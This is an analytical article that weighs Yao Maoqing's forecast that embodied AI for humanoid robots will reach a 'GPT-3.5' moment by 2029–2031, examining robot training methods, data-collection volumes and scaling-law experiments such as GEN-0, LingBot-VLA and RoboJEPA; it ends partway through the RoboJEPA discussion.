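# Yao Maoqing's prediction that humanoid robots will reach a "GPT-3.5" moment within five years, and the evidence for and against it

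## What Yao Maoqing predicted

Humanoid robots have a human-like upper body and arms. Their makers want them to work in places built for people, such as factories, hotels and homes. Some models can already sprint and kickbox to some extent. But robots still don't adapt easily to new situations and tasks, and Wang Xingxing, who heads the Chinese maker Unitree, thinks this is holding the industry back (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The industry hopes to fix this with better embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot's body.

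In September 2026 Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at the Shanghai robot maker AGIBOT, predicted that embodied AI would take three to five years to reach the level of GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

### The statement in Macau

Yao spoke on 8 September at the Fortune Leaders Forum, a conference in Macau. The business magazine Fortune published his remarks six days later in *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years* (Ang, 2026). "As models keep maturing," Yao told the audience, embodied AI "will reach GPT-3.5". He was less precise about the date, saying that people "differ somewhat on timing" but "overall it's within the 3-to-5-year ..."

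Counted from that day, the window runs from September 2029 to September 2031. Fortune's headline gives only the upper limit, "within 5 years," so readers could think Yao considered 2027 or 2028 plausible. Nothing he said in Macau suggests he did. The headline also applies the forecast to humanoids, but the quotation is about embodied AI, which is software that could run on robots of other shapes. Yao presented the window as the range of opinion in his industry, and he didn't give a most likely year or a probability in the remarks Ang quoted.

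Five months earlier, at AGIBOT's partner conference in Shanghai on 17 April, a reporter asked Yao how long embodied AI would need to catch up with large language models. "I think it will take four to five years," he answered, according to *The 'deployment era inaugural year' of embodied intelligence has arrived*, a translated report by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体APP (2026). That would be between spring 2030 and spring 2031, around the middle of the window he gave in Macau.

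In April, Yao compared robotics to language models. He said it is roughly where they were in 2017 and 2018, just after the appearance of the transformer, the neural-network design on which they run. ChatGPT came out in 2022, four to five years later. The comparison gives a date only if robotics advances at the same pace, and language models are the only case behind that estimate.

Yao also described a "progress bar" towards what he and his questioner called the GPT-3 moment, named after the predecessor of GPT-3.5. He put AGIBOT's progress at 5% to 10% up to early 2026 and thought it might reach 20% to 30% by the end of the year. The report's headline gives 30% as the current figure. Yao did not say what the bar measures. The only quantity he connected with it was the monthly output of training data, which had grown at least tenfold since March, so the percentages are better read as describing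 data supply than what robots can do.

### What GPT-3.5 stands for

GPT-3.5 was OpenAI's name for a series of models it had trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (AIwire, 2022). One of them finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, for conversation and released the result to the public as ChatGPT at the end of November.

The model therefore preceded the event that made it famous by most of a year. A "GPT-3.5 moment" for robots could likewise mean a capable model in a laboratory or a product that the public can use, and people in the industry do not always distinguish the two. An executive in China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) meant the moment when a technology becomes known outside niche circles. Ang also introduces Yao's forecast as one about robots gaining widespread public awareness.

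But Ang also explains the comparison in a way that could be tested. She writes that ChatGPT was the first AI service that could do common, everyday tasks, and not just specialised ones, with a success rate between 80% and 90%. This is her explanation, not a quotation from Yao, and she cites no measurement for the figure. ChatGPT's early success rate depended heavily on what people asked and how they asked it. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that it could fail a question in one wording and answer it in another. The figure is a rough description of ChatGPT's early performance, but it is the closest the forecast comes to a definition. On this reading, robots reach the GPT-3.5 milestone when they can do common, everyday tasks with 80% to 90% success.

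### Breadth and reliability

Under that definition, a robot must handle many ordinary jobs, including ones nobody specially prepared it for, and do them reliably. Engineers express reliability as a success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated standard of completion.

A robot can be reliable without having breadth. In June 2026 AGIBOT's robots completed more than 64,000 factory tasks on a six-day livestream with a reported success rate of 99.99%, far above what the milestone requires, but the company had trained them for that work. A robot that attempted any chore in any kitchen but failed at half of them would have breadth without reliability. Yao himself says robots still lack breadth. In April he said that they mostly carry out tasks "in single scenarios" and cannot yet plan a long job or adapt as they go.

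This explains how he can have two timetables. In a July interview in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), he said he expected large-scale deployment in factories in 2026 and 2027. In April he had said that shops and other commercial settings would take longer than industry, because they require more versatile software and bring robots into close contact with the public. Large-scale deployment in factories by 2027 would therefore support his July forecast without settling the one he made in Macau.

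The definition also leaves much unspecified, including what counts as a task. Suppose that clearing a table takes ten separate movements, and the robot gets each one right 90% of the time. If the failures are independent and the robot cannot correct them, it clears the whole table in about 35% of attempts (0.9^10). At 80% per movement, it succeeds in about 11%. To clear the table nine times in ten, it would need to get each movement right about 99% of the time. A robot that notices a mistake and tries again will do better than this, but the gap is wide enough that "90% success" means little unless we know whether it refers to a single movement or the whole chore.

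Where the robot is tested matters as much. ChatGPT took questions from strangers, so the fair equivalent for a robot is an unseen environment, a place whose rooms and objects did not appear in its training data. A success rate from the developer's own mock kitchen is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in anyone else's. Fortune's explanation also leaves out speed. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt correctly has completed the task, but it is too slow to be useful by most other standards.

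Human help is the easiest of these to overlook. A person may be steering the robot from a distance (teleoperation), stepping in only when it gets stuck, or putting the objects back after each try. All three can produce a good video and a high success rate. The comparison with language models doesn't help much here, because a ChatGPT user who got a bad answer could rephrase the question, but nobody can undo a robot dropping a pan of hot oil. Reliability of 80% to 90% may therefore be much less useful in a kitchen than it was in a chat window.

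### What factories measure

Yao applied a stricter standard for industrial use. He said in Macau that it is "genuinely difficult" for today's humanoid companies to make a robot that runs stably inside a factory. Industrial customers judge a robot by its success rate, cycle time, stability and cost, and do not care which technology is inside it.

Success rate is the share of parts that the robot handles correctly, and Yao's target was "100% efficacy", not 80% or 90%. Cycle time is how long the robot takes to do the job once, which must be short enough to keep up with the machines and people on either side. On a tablet production line at Longcheer, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, AGIBOT's robots at first took nearly 100 seconds. By April the company had cut this to between 18 and 20 seconds, which 钛媒体APP described as equal to or better than human speed. Stability is how long the robot keeps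 working at that standard without stopping or needing help. Yao said at the same event that filming a demonstration in a factory is easy, but running around the clock without errors is "extremely difficult". Cost covers the robot and its upkeep, set against the wages it saves. Yao reasoned that a robot lasts two or three years at a workstation that would otherwise need two shifts, so it has to cost less than two workers' salaries over that time.

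The four measures show how far the milestone falls short of what a factory needs. A robot that completes a repetition every 20 seconds makes 180 attempts an hour. At 90% success, it would make 18 mistakes an hour that someone has to fix, and no production manager would keep it. The measures also don't test whether a robot can do many different jobs. A robot with perfect scores on all four may be able to do only one job at one bench, so the scores are evidence only about the reliability half of the forecast.

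### The appeal to a scaling law

Yao makes a different argument for breadth. He said in Macau that most teams in the industry believe embodied AI will follow the "exponential scaling law" familiar from large language models. As data and the number of parameters grow, "there will definitely be a step-up in intelligence."

A scaling law is a regular mathematical relation between a model's error and its number of parameters, or the amount of data or computation used to train it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In robotics the network is now often a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements for the robot to make. If a VLA's errors shrink as predictably as those of language models did, then progress towards the milestone depends largely on having the money and time to keep collecting recordings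 and training larger models.

"Exponential" is a misleading word for the relation, though. In language models it is a power law, so developers must multiply the data by the same factor each time they want to cut the error by a given proportion. Improvement is steady but gets more and more expensive. Getting enough data is harder for robots than for chatbots, because the internet already contained the text, while somebody has to record most robot movements on purpose. A lower average error also doesn't guarantee any particular new ability, such as working in a stranger's kitchen. Yao's "definitely" is too strong for the evidence he gave in Macau, which was what most teams believe. Experiments can test that belief directly, and much of the case for his forecast depends on their results.

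### AGIBOT and Yao's stake in the forecast

AGIBOT, whose Chinese name is Zhiyuan, was founded in February 2023, according to Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line* (2026). Fortune calls Yao a co-founder, but a Reuters story carried by The Financial Express named two former Huawei employees, Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui, as the founders. AGIBOT's own releases describe Yao as a partner, senior vice-president and president of the embodied AI business unit, the part of the company that has to make his prediction come true.

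The company's main robots differ in body and purpose. AGIBOT (2026) presented the A2 as a full-sized humanoid for showrooms and guided tours, and the X2 as a half-sized one for entertainment, research and education. Both walk on legs. The G2, the company's industrial model, is a wheeled mobile manipulator with a humanoid torso and arms, or "semi-humanoid", according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026). AGIBOT has since added newer versions, including the A3 and the G2 Max, and also makes four-legged robots and a commercial cleaning robot.

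Sources differ on whether the wheeled G2 counts as a humanoid. AGIBOT included it in the "humanoid" range that it took to the CES trade show in January 2026, but AGIBOT's *Humanoid Robots*, a page in its online shop, lists six models, all from the legged A and X series. The Shanghai government's article called all 15,000 robots that AGIBOT had built by June humanoid, though the 15,000th was a G2. Industry counts commonly include wheeled machines with a human-like upper body. The classification matters for the forecast because the G2 is the robot in AGIBOT's factory demonstrations, and RBTX's *AGIBOT G2*, a datasheet from an online robot marketplace, recommends it for controlled indoor environments. Ordinary homes are less controlled because they have stairs and clutter.

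Yao is also chairman and chief executive of Maniformer, a data company that AGIBOT incubated. EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity* (2026) reports that Maniformer started in February 2026 and had raised several hundred million yuan by May. According to Yicai Global's *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck*, it supplies other robotics companies with recordings from real robots, simulated data and human demonstrations. Yao was candid about the attraction of this business in April, saying that "those selling shovels are the first to make money". His role bears on the scaling argument because Maniformer's customers will need to keep buying data if more data reliably makes better robots.

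AGIBOT gains from the forecast as well. Caixin's *AgiBot Begins Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) confirmed that the company has begun preparing to list its shares, and TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026) shows that investors already expect a lot of it. Under the company's published plan, which KrASIA set out in English, robots would overtake human productivity in manufacturing, logistics and services from 2030 onwards, well within Yao's window. These interests don't make him wrong, and few people see as much of the industry's private data as he does. But they are a reason to give more weight to what he said against his own interest, such as how hard it is to keep a robot running in a factory, than to his confidence about the next advance in intelligence.

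## How robots are trained and how much data they have

Yao's forecast relies on scaling. In July 2026, two months before he spoke in Macau, he used the same argument to give an earlier date. He told reporters that if the GPT-3.5 moment means that general abilities clearly begin to emerge, the industry might see key progress between the end of 2027 and early 2028. *一亿小时，通往物理AI的涌现时刻*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, identifies data as the main variable behind that estimate. To judge the estimate, we need to know how robots learn from recordings and how many recordings exist.

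### From a camera image to a movement

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper by the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, describes a typical VLA. The model consists of two neural networks. The first is a vision-language model that was trained on pictures and text before Xiaomi added any robot data, which gives it some ability to recognize objects such as shoes and shelves. The second produces the robot's movements and is smaller, which helps it run quickly. In the mid-sized version, the first network has 4.4 billion parameters and the second has about 600 million.

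Suppose someone tells the robot to put the shoes on the rack. The robot's cameras take pictures, and the vision-language model processes them together with the words. The second network uses the results and the robot's state, such as the position of its arms, to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that specifies how far each gripper should move and turn from where it is now. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process. If a shoe slips, the next pictures will show it, and the robot can try to pick it up, provided its training prepared it for something similar.

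The second network produces movements by flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of an action chunk and adjusts them in five steps until they form a plausible movement. The random start helps because there is usually more than one good way to do a chore. If half the people in the recordings reach around a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that learned the average would drive the gripper into the cup. With different random starting points, the second network can produce a movement around either side.

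### The training objective

During training, the second network sees a recorded movement mixed with noise and has to work out how to get back to the recording. For each example, training tries to reduce this error:

L_flow(θ) = ‖v_θ(o, l, s, x, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

The camera images are o, the instruction is l and the robot's state is s. The recorded action chunk is a, and ε is random noise of the same size. The number τ, between 0 and 1, is the recording's share of the mixture x = τa + (1 − τ)ε. The network has parameters θ, and its output v_θ is the direction and distance it would move the mixture. The correct output is a − ε, the straight line from the noise to the recording. The double bars denote the distance between the network's output and the correct one, and squaring it makes large errors count for more.

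Suppose the recorded movement is a single number, 3 units forward, and the noise is −2. At τ = 0.6 the mixture is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1, and the correct output is 3 − (−2) = 5. When the robot is working, it has no recording, so it starts from the noise at −2 and adds a fifth of the network's output to the number at each of five steps. If the network has learned perfectly, the number goes through −1, 0, 1 and 2 and reaches 3.

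Xiaomi's full objective has two more terms:

L = L_flow + L_reg + 0.1 L_text

L_reg trains the vision-language model to propose several movements of its own and to predict how far off each one is. Only the proposal closest to the recording counts toward the movement error. This speeds up learning. L_text keeps training the model to predict words about pictures, so that it doesn't lose its language ability while it learns to move. The researchers found that the second network did worse when it had access to the vision-language model's proposed movements. They suspect it was copying the proposals, so they hid them from it.

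This objective doesn't measure whether the shoe ended up on the rack. The movement terms reward the model for moving as a person did, and a small error can matter a lot if it comes just as the gripper closes. Yao acknowledged a version of this problem in July, when he said that learning from demonstrations alone rarely gets a robot reliably above 99% success in open environments. AGIBOT therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which robots attempt the job themselves and the model learns from the results.

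### Two stages of training

Xiaomi pre-trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of data recorded with handheld grippers in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. Because labelling it all by hand would have taken far too long, software cut the recordings into equal pieces and another AI model described what changed in each one, such as an object being moved. The labelling took about two weeks.

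After this stage, the model could predict how a handheld gripper should move to bring about a described change. It couldn't yet control a robot, and people don't normally give instructions by describing the change they want. Post-training addressed both problems with about 10,000 more hours of data, including more than 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots and 1,000 hours of gripper recordings paired with ordinary commands. The model expresses arm movements relative to the gripper's current position, so "forward" means the same thing for a handheld gripper and a robot arm.

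Xiaomi could use about ten hours of cheaper pre-training data for every hour of post-training data. Scaling experiments are needed to measure how much the extra pre-training improves the robot.

### AGIBOT's GO models

AGIBOT's first general model, GO-1, came out in March 2025 and relied much more on data from robots. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) describes how operators steered 100 robots through 217 tasks in a 4,000-square-metre facility with mock homes, shops, restaurants, offices and factories. They made 1,001,552 recordings totalling 2,976 hours. Yao told China Daily that even pouring water required nearly 100 good examples (*Tech startup eyes cheaper robots, new applications*, 2025).

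GO-1 also learned from videos of people. A video doesn't contain the commands a robot would need to copy the movement, so the developers first trained a separate model to compress the visible action into a simple code, called a latent action. One part of GO-1 learned to plan in this code, and another part turned the plan into robot movements.

AGIBOT launched the next version, GO-2, on 9 April 2026, according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT releases GO-2 foundation model for embodied AI* (2026). The company had found that its robots could make a sensible plan and then fail to follow it. AGIBOT's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* explains that GO-2 splits the work between a slow planner, which sets out a rough sequence of actions, and a faster module, which adjusts each movement to what the cameras see. During training, AGIBOT gave the faster module slightly wrong plans so that it would learn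 to cope with them. AGIBOT trained GO-2 on "tens of thousands of hours" of data, at least several times what it had for GO-1.

KrASIA reported that, as of April, AGIBOT planned to release GO-3 in the third quarter with tens to hundreds of times as much data as GO-2. Yao launched a version called GO-3 Preview slightly late, on 29 October, and AGIBOT intends to release it openly by the end of 2026 (路, 2026, *智元GO-3 Preview与Genie Master计划全面开源*).

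GO-3 Preview is a single model that interprets the task, predicts what the scene will look like next, and chooses the movement. AGIBOT calls it a World Reasoning Action Model. One component picks out the visual details that matter for control, such as an object's position and shape, and another predicts the future scene in a single step. The prediction could help with long tasks, because the robot can compare the predicted scene with the goal before it moves.

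NetEase's *刚刚，国产模型拿下三大榜单第一！年底全面开源* (2026), an enthusiastic launch report, says GO-3 Preview can do hundreds of tasks "out of the box" and ranked first on three robotics benchmarks. On RoboDojo, one of the three, it beat general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But a model can rank first on a hard benchmark and still fail often. Xiaomi's model led RoboDojo's simulated tests in July with a success rate of only about 14%.

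### Ways of collecting data

Yao describes the data a robot needs as a pyramid. Cheap and varied recordings at the bottom teach the model how objects and spaces behave. Teleoperated demonstrations in the middle adapt the model to particular jobs, and the robot's own attempts at real work form the top. Companies disagree mostly about how to build the bottom layer.

Teleoperation gives the most direct data. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset or a motion-capture suit, and the robot copies the operator's movements while recording the position of every joint. A model can learn from these recordings without converting a human's movements into a robot's. But every recording requires both a robot and a person. Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026) quotes He He, a vice-president of JD Technology, as saying that a year earlier eight hours of work with a robot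 might produce one usable hour of data. Operators also work slowly because they can't feel what the robot is touching. Few households want a robot and its equipment brought in for the day, so the recordings tend to come from a small number of places.

Yao told Gasgoo that collecting tens of thousands of hours this way could take thousands of robots six months of continuous work. That looks too pessimistic, because even at JD's old rate of one usable hour per robot per day, 1,000 robots would produce 125,000 hours in 125 working days. Yao's company also sells the main alternative, which is collecting data without a robot.

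To collect handheld-gripper data, a person does a task with an instrumented gripper like the one on a robot's arm while cameras record the scene. Yao says this costs about half as much as collecting data with robots, and less than a third as much in some settings. Maniformer, the data company he heads, had made 20,000 sets of its recording devices by the end of August. It also released a million hours of data collected without robots, covering more than 500 types of task. A person's arm can reach and twist in ways that a robot's can't, so the model still needs some robot data afterwards. The amount varies a lot. Xiaomi used thousands of hours of robot data to prepare its model for general use, while the American startup Generalist reports that its GEN-1 model learned some individual tasks with about one hour each.

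Video of people can be cheaper still, especially if it already exists. But it doesn't show how hard a hand is gripping, and the object often hides the fingers. Yao is particularly critical of internet video, complaining that much of it is entertainment in which people may even fly (韦 and 张, 2026, *智元姚卯青：世界模型需要能预测下一步状态，需要“亿小时”量级真实世界数据*). Robots need to see pushing, pulling and twisting, and how soft objects and liquids respond. Some companies therefore pay people to record ordinary work. Spirit AI, a Beijing startup, has around 1,000 contractors who wear data-collection equipment at home or in factories, according to the Reuters story *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (AsiaOne, 2026).

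Training in simulation requires no robots or contractors, and developers can change the room or the objects as often as they like. AGIBOT's Genie Sim 3.0 can generate tens of thousands of scenes in minutes, according to EqualOcean's *AGIBOT Launches Open-Source LLM-Driven Simulation Platform Genie Sim 3.0 at CES*. AGIBOT also says that GO-2, after training only in simulation, succeeded in 82.9% of real-world tests, though its announcement doesn't describe the tasks. The results depend on how well the simulator reproduces the physics. Gao Yang, Spirit AI's co-founder and chief scientist, told Reuters that simulators handle rigid objects well but still have trouble with flexible ones, such as electric cables.

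Gao also questioned how carefully people need to make each recording. At some Chinese training centres, operators may repeat a movement more than 50 times to get one clean example. Spirit AI says its models improved faster with "dirty data", its term for data with a wider range of motions. This makes sense, because a robot trained only on perfect movements has no example of how to recover from a bad one. But this is the company's account of its own experience, without published measurements.

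Generalist compared eight pre-training datasets in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025. The datasets ranged from recordings of specific tasks to recordings in which people could do anything. Generalist concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but the differences it measured were small. On each of three groups of tasks, the worst dataset gave a prediction error less than 5% above the best. A gap that size might still matter at the moment of grasping, but it is modest support for such a general conclusion.

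The best mix also depends on what the company is selling. Liu Dong, head of the Chinese company Xingyuanzhi, wants to concentrate on single settings because he thinks this will put robots to work sooner. That is a reasonable plan for a factory supplier, but it won't prepare a robot to work in a home kitchen it has never seen.

### How many hours there are

Companies usually measure their data in hours, which makes the totals look easier to compare than they are.

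| Date | Whose data | Hours | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AGIBOT, for GO-1 | 2,976 | Teleoperation |
| November 2025 | Generalist | 270,000 | Real-world handling of objects |
| Early 2026 | Spirit AI | Just over 100,000 | Real-world interaction |
| April 2026 | Generalist | Over 500,000 | Wearable devices on people |
| April 2026 | Whole world, by Yao's estimate | About 500,000 | "High-quality" data |
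| July 2026 | Xiaomi, for pre-training | Over 100,000 | Handheld grippers |
| August 2026 | Maniformer | 1,000,000 | Recordings without a robot |

These figures can't all be measuring the same thing. Yao's estimate for the whole world was no larger than what Generalist alone reported in the same month. Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, has put the industry's total at about 100,000 hours, which is less than several companies each say they have.

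Timing explains part of the difference. In November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours of data and was adding over 10,000 a week, enough to reach roughly half a million by April. At that rate, an estimate can be out of date in a few months. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) reports that before 2026 even the highest figures barely exceeded 100,000 hours, which fits Wang's number but not Generalist's.

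The definitions probably matter more. Someone who counts only robot recordings will leave out nearly everything Generalist and Maniformer have. "High-quality" could exclude much of the rest, depending on who defines it. A company may count all the hours its contractors spent recording or only the hours that passed its checks, and JD's experience suggests the first number could be eight times the second. Most of the data is also private, so outsiders can't check for duplicates or whether two companies bought the same recordings.

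Even a detailed public dataset can be hard to interpret. The GO-1 paper says its recordings typically last about 30 seconds, but its total hours and number of recordings imply an average of less than 11 seconds. The team may have counted parts of longer recordings separately. For these reasons, the figures in the table are better evidence of growth, from thousands of hours to hundreds of thousands or more in under two years, than of how companies rank.

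### Yao's comparison with speech

At AGIBOT's partner conference in April, Yao compared these totals with the text used to train language models. KrASIA quotes him as saying that GPT-5 used 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training total, so that figure is Yao's own. To convert tokens into speaking time, he assumed that a token is about 0.75 English words and that a person speaks 150 words a minute.

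The tokens come to 75 trillion words, which would take 500 billion minutes, or about 8.3 billion hours, to say aloud. Yao rounded this up to ten billion hours. The unrounded figure is almost 17,000 times his 500,000 hours of robot data.

But an hour of speech isn't directly comparable to an hour of robot data. At Yao's speed, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. AGIBOT's robots for GO-1 each had eight cameras and recorded 30 times a second, so an hour produced 108,000 sets of joint positions and 864,000 images. The robot data is much larger, but most of it is repetitive. An image taken a thirtieth of a second after the last one adds very little, while almost every word in a sentence adds something.

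Yao's choice to convert text into hours of speech is also arbitrary. Reading the same text at 250 words a minute would take 5 billion hours. Gao Jiyang, who heads the Chinese robotics company Xinghaitu, also started from the tokens used for models like GPT and arrived at between 1 million and 10 million hours of robot data. Yao's total for speech is over 8,000 times Gao's lower figure. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the conversion method, we can't use it to predict when robots will have enough data.

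Yao's own target doesn't follow from his comparison either. In July he argued that physical data carries much less information than text, and that robots might therefore need on the order of 100 million hours. If an hour of robot data taught a model less than an hour of speech does, they should need more than 8 billion hours. There are good reasons to expect a smaller requirement. VLAs begin with a vision-language model, so they don't have to learn from robot data what a cup is or what "put it away" means. They also only need to do ordinary chores, a narrower goal than answering questions about everything people have written. But these reasons don't explain why the figure should be 100 million. Gasgoo's September article treats it as an industry judgement that today's data is far from sufficient, rather than an engineering result.

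The target of 100 million hours is at least practical, since 50,000 people could reach it in a year if each recorded 2,000 usable hours. Reaching 8.3 billion hours in a year at the same rate would take more than 4 million people. Maniformer's goal for 2026 is the capacity to produce about 10 million hours, so several companies of that size could collect 100 million well before Yao's forecast period ends in 2031. Data volume alone therefore doesn't rule out his forecast, but nobody has yet shown that 100 million hours would be enough.

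### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar comparison in the journal Science Robotics in August 2025. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years (roughly 877 million hours) to read the text used to train a large language model, and he called the shortage of equivalent robot data a "100,000-year data gap". Yao's estimate is higher, at around 950,000 years, largely because he assumed more text and a person speaking it aloud rather than reading it.

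Goldberg doubted that simulation, internet video or teleoperation would close the gap soon. He suggested that companies first use conventional engineering, including hand-written programs for geometry and control, to make robots useful enough to sell. The robots could then collect data while they worked. His examples were Waymo's self-driving cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

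Companies that collect data without robots avoid part of this problem, because their output doesn't depend on how many robots they own. Generalist even titled a section of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". That was premature by Goldberg's estimate, since Generalist would need almost 1,700 years to collect 877 million hours at 10,000 hours a week. Its claim is plausible only if robots can learn from far fewer hours than language models, for the same reasons that might justify Yao's smaller target. Goldberg's number is open to the same criticism as Yao's, because it measures human reading time rather than how much a robot has to learn.

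Goldberg's remedy is close to what AGIBOT says it is already doing. In April, Peng Zhihui, its president and chief technology officer, described a "data flywheel" in which deploying more robots brings in more data, which makes the robots better. If all 15,000 robots that AGIBOT had built by June recorded eight hours a day for 300 days, they would produce 36 million hours of data in a year. But many of them are entertainers or guides, and a robot that moves tablets on a production line sees nearly the same thing every 20 seconds. Its recordings may help it avoid rare mistakes at that job, but they contain few of the objects and rooms it would find in a home.

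## Does more data make robots more capable?

Collecting 100 million hours of recordings is worth the expense only if robots keep improving as the data grows. At a forum in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, Yao predicted that this much data would give robots a basic success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, another Wallstreetcn report. That is slightly below the 80% to 90% that Ang gave for ChatGPT, so even by Yao's own estimate, 100 million hours might not quite reach the GPT-3.5 milestone.

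Yao sees other obstacles besides a shortage of data. He told the forum that robots still lack a shared way of representing the physical world across different tasks and machines, and that learning by trial and error is slow and can break expensive parts. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports that a growing number of engineers see the data shortage as the most superficial of the industry's problems. Since late 2025, several teams have run experiments that test Yao's claim that more data and larger models will bring a step-up in intelligence.

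### What a power law predicts

The simplest scaling law for data is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the model's error, D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), so halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. If α is 0.5, that means four times the data. If α is 0.1, it means 1,024 times.

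Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the errors of language models followed power laws in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Researchers now often write the law with a separate term for each cause:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

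Here N is the number of parameters, and E is the error that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The law was valuable because a developer could train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The exponents proved less certain than the shape of the curve. Kaplan's team concluded that developers should spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that models and datasets should grow in equal proportion. *Physical AI* attributes most of the difference to how the two teams counted parameters and computation, and to their training settings. If exponents depend on such choices even for text, we should be cautious about applying them to robots.

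### From lower error to new abilities

The error these laws describe is an average over many small predictions, such as the next piece of text or the next robot movement, so it doesn't show which jobs the robot can finish.

As in the table-clearing example, small failures add up over a long chore. With 20 movements and no way to correct a mistake, halving the failures per movement changes success at the whole chore like this:

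| Failures per movement | Success at one movement | Success at the 20-movement chore |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% |

Someone who watched only the chore would see a robot that was useless for a long time and then improved quickly, even though the underlying skill improved by the same proportion in each row. The improvement might not feel sudden to the people paying for it, because with an exponent of 0.3, each row would take about ten times as much data as the row above. Going from 12% to 60% would take about a hundred times as much.

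A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with what Yao calls a step-up, but doesn't guarantee one. How much data a robot needs before it improves at a chore depends on how long the chore is and how much error it tolerates, and the law includes neither. The success rate on a short task that tolerates error may rise gradually from the start, while the rate on a long one may stay near zero even with the largest dataset anyone can afford.

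### GEN-0 and LingBot-VLA

Generalist published the largest early experiment in November 2025. It pre-trained copies of its GEN-0 model on different portions of its 270,000 hours of recordings, then trained each copy on the same 16 groups of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. The copies with more pre-training predicted movements more accurately in all 16 groups, and the errors fitted the power law above. For one group, sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes, the company used this relationship to estimate the error it would get from a billion recordings.

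That estimate assumes, as Generalist's formula does, that the error approaches zero as the data grows. The usual formula for language models includes some error that more data can't remove. The two formulas can give almost the same results over the range a company has measured, yet predict very different errors for a thousand times as much data.

Generalist also found that its 1-billion-parameter model levelled off early as training data increased, while its 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving. This supports Yao's view that models have to grow along with the data. Larger models are harder to run on a robot, though, because each movement must be computed quickly. According to 申, Yao said that AGIBOT's current models, which have fewer than 10 billion parameters, produce output 10 to 20 times a second on computers near the robot. He expects models several times larger to need better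 processors, more memory and faster connections.

Generalist's tests on real robots are consistent with its error curves. In blind comparisons, models with more pre-training had higher success rates after 5.6 hours of training on the task itself. The company's best results, up to 99%, came from models that also had more than 550 hours of data for the task. These results are good evidence that pre-training reduces the task-specific training a robot needs to learn a new job, but they show that robots can perform trained tasks reliably, not that they can handle a wide range of tasks.

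*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of LingBot-VLA, a model trained on teleoperated recordings of nine kinds of two-armed robot. The researchers increased the pre-training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested the model on 25 tasks with three kinds of real robot. Success rose as the data increased and showed no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. The trend was broadly similar on each kind of robot.

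However, the finished model succeeded in only about 17% of attempts across the full set of 100 tasks, even though it had 130 demonstrations of each task and was tested at a table with the same robots that had recorded them. Success also varied widely between tasks. On one kind of robot, the model succeeded in all 15 attempts at one task and in none of its attempts at dozens of others. "No saturation" at this level means there is a lot of room to improve, but it doesn't show how much data would raise the average to 80%.

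### RoboJEPA and late-arriving skills

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to direct evidence for a step-up. It describes a world model, developed at Meta, that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a particular movement. The robot starts with a photograph of the desired result and uses the model to predict the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements. It then carries out the beginning of the sequence whose predicted outcome looks most like the photograph.

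The team trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot activity from public datasets. About two-fifths of those hours came from AGIBOT's own collection. The prediction error fell smoothly with the computation C used in training, but a slightly bent curve fitted it better than an ordinary power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

The exponent here changes gradually as C grows, whereas in an ordinary power law it is constant. The researchers fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. On recordings from a real robot, the predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.002 for the ordinary law. The floor E was about 0.22, and the largest models' errors were already close to it.

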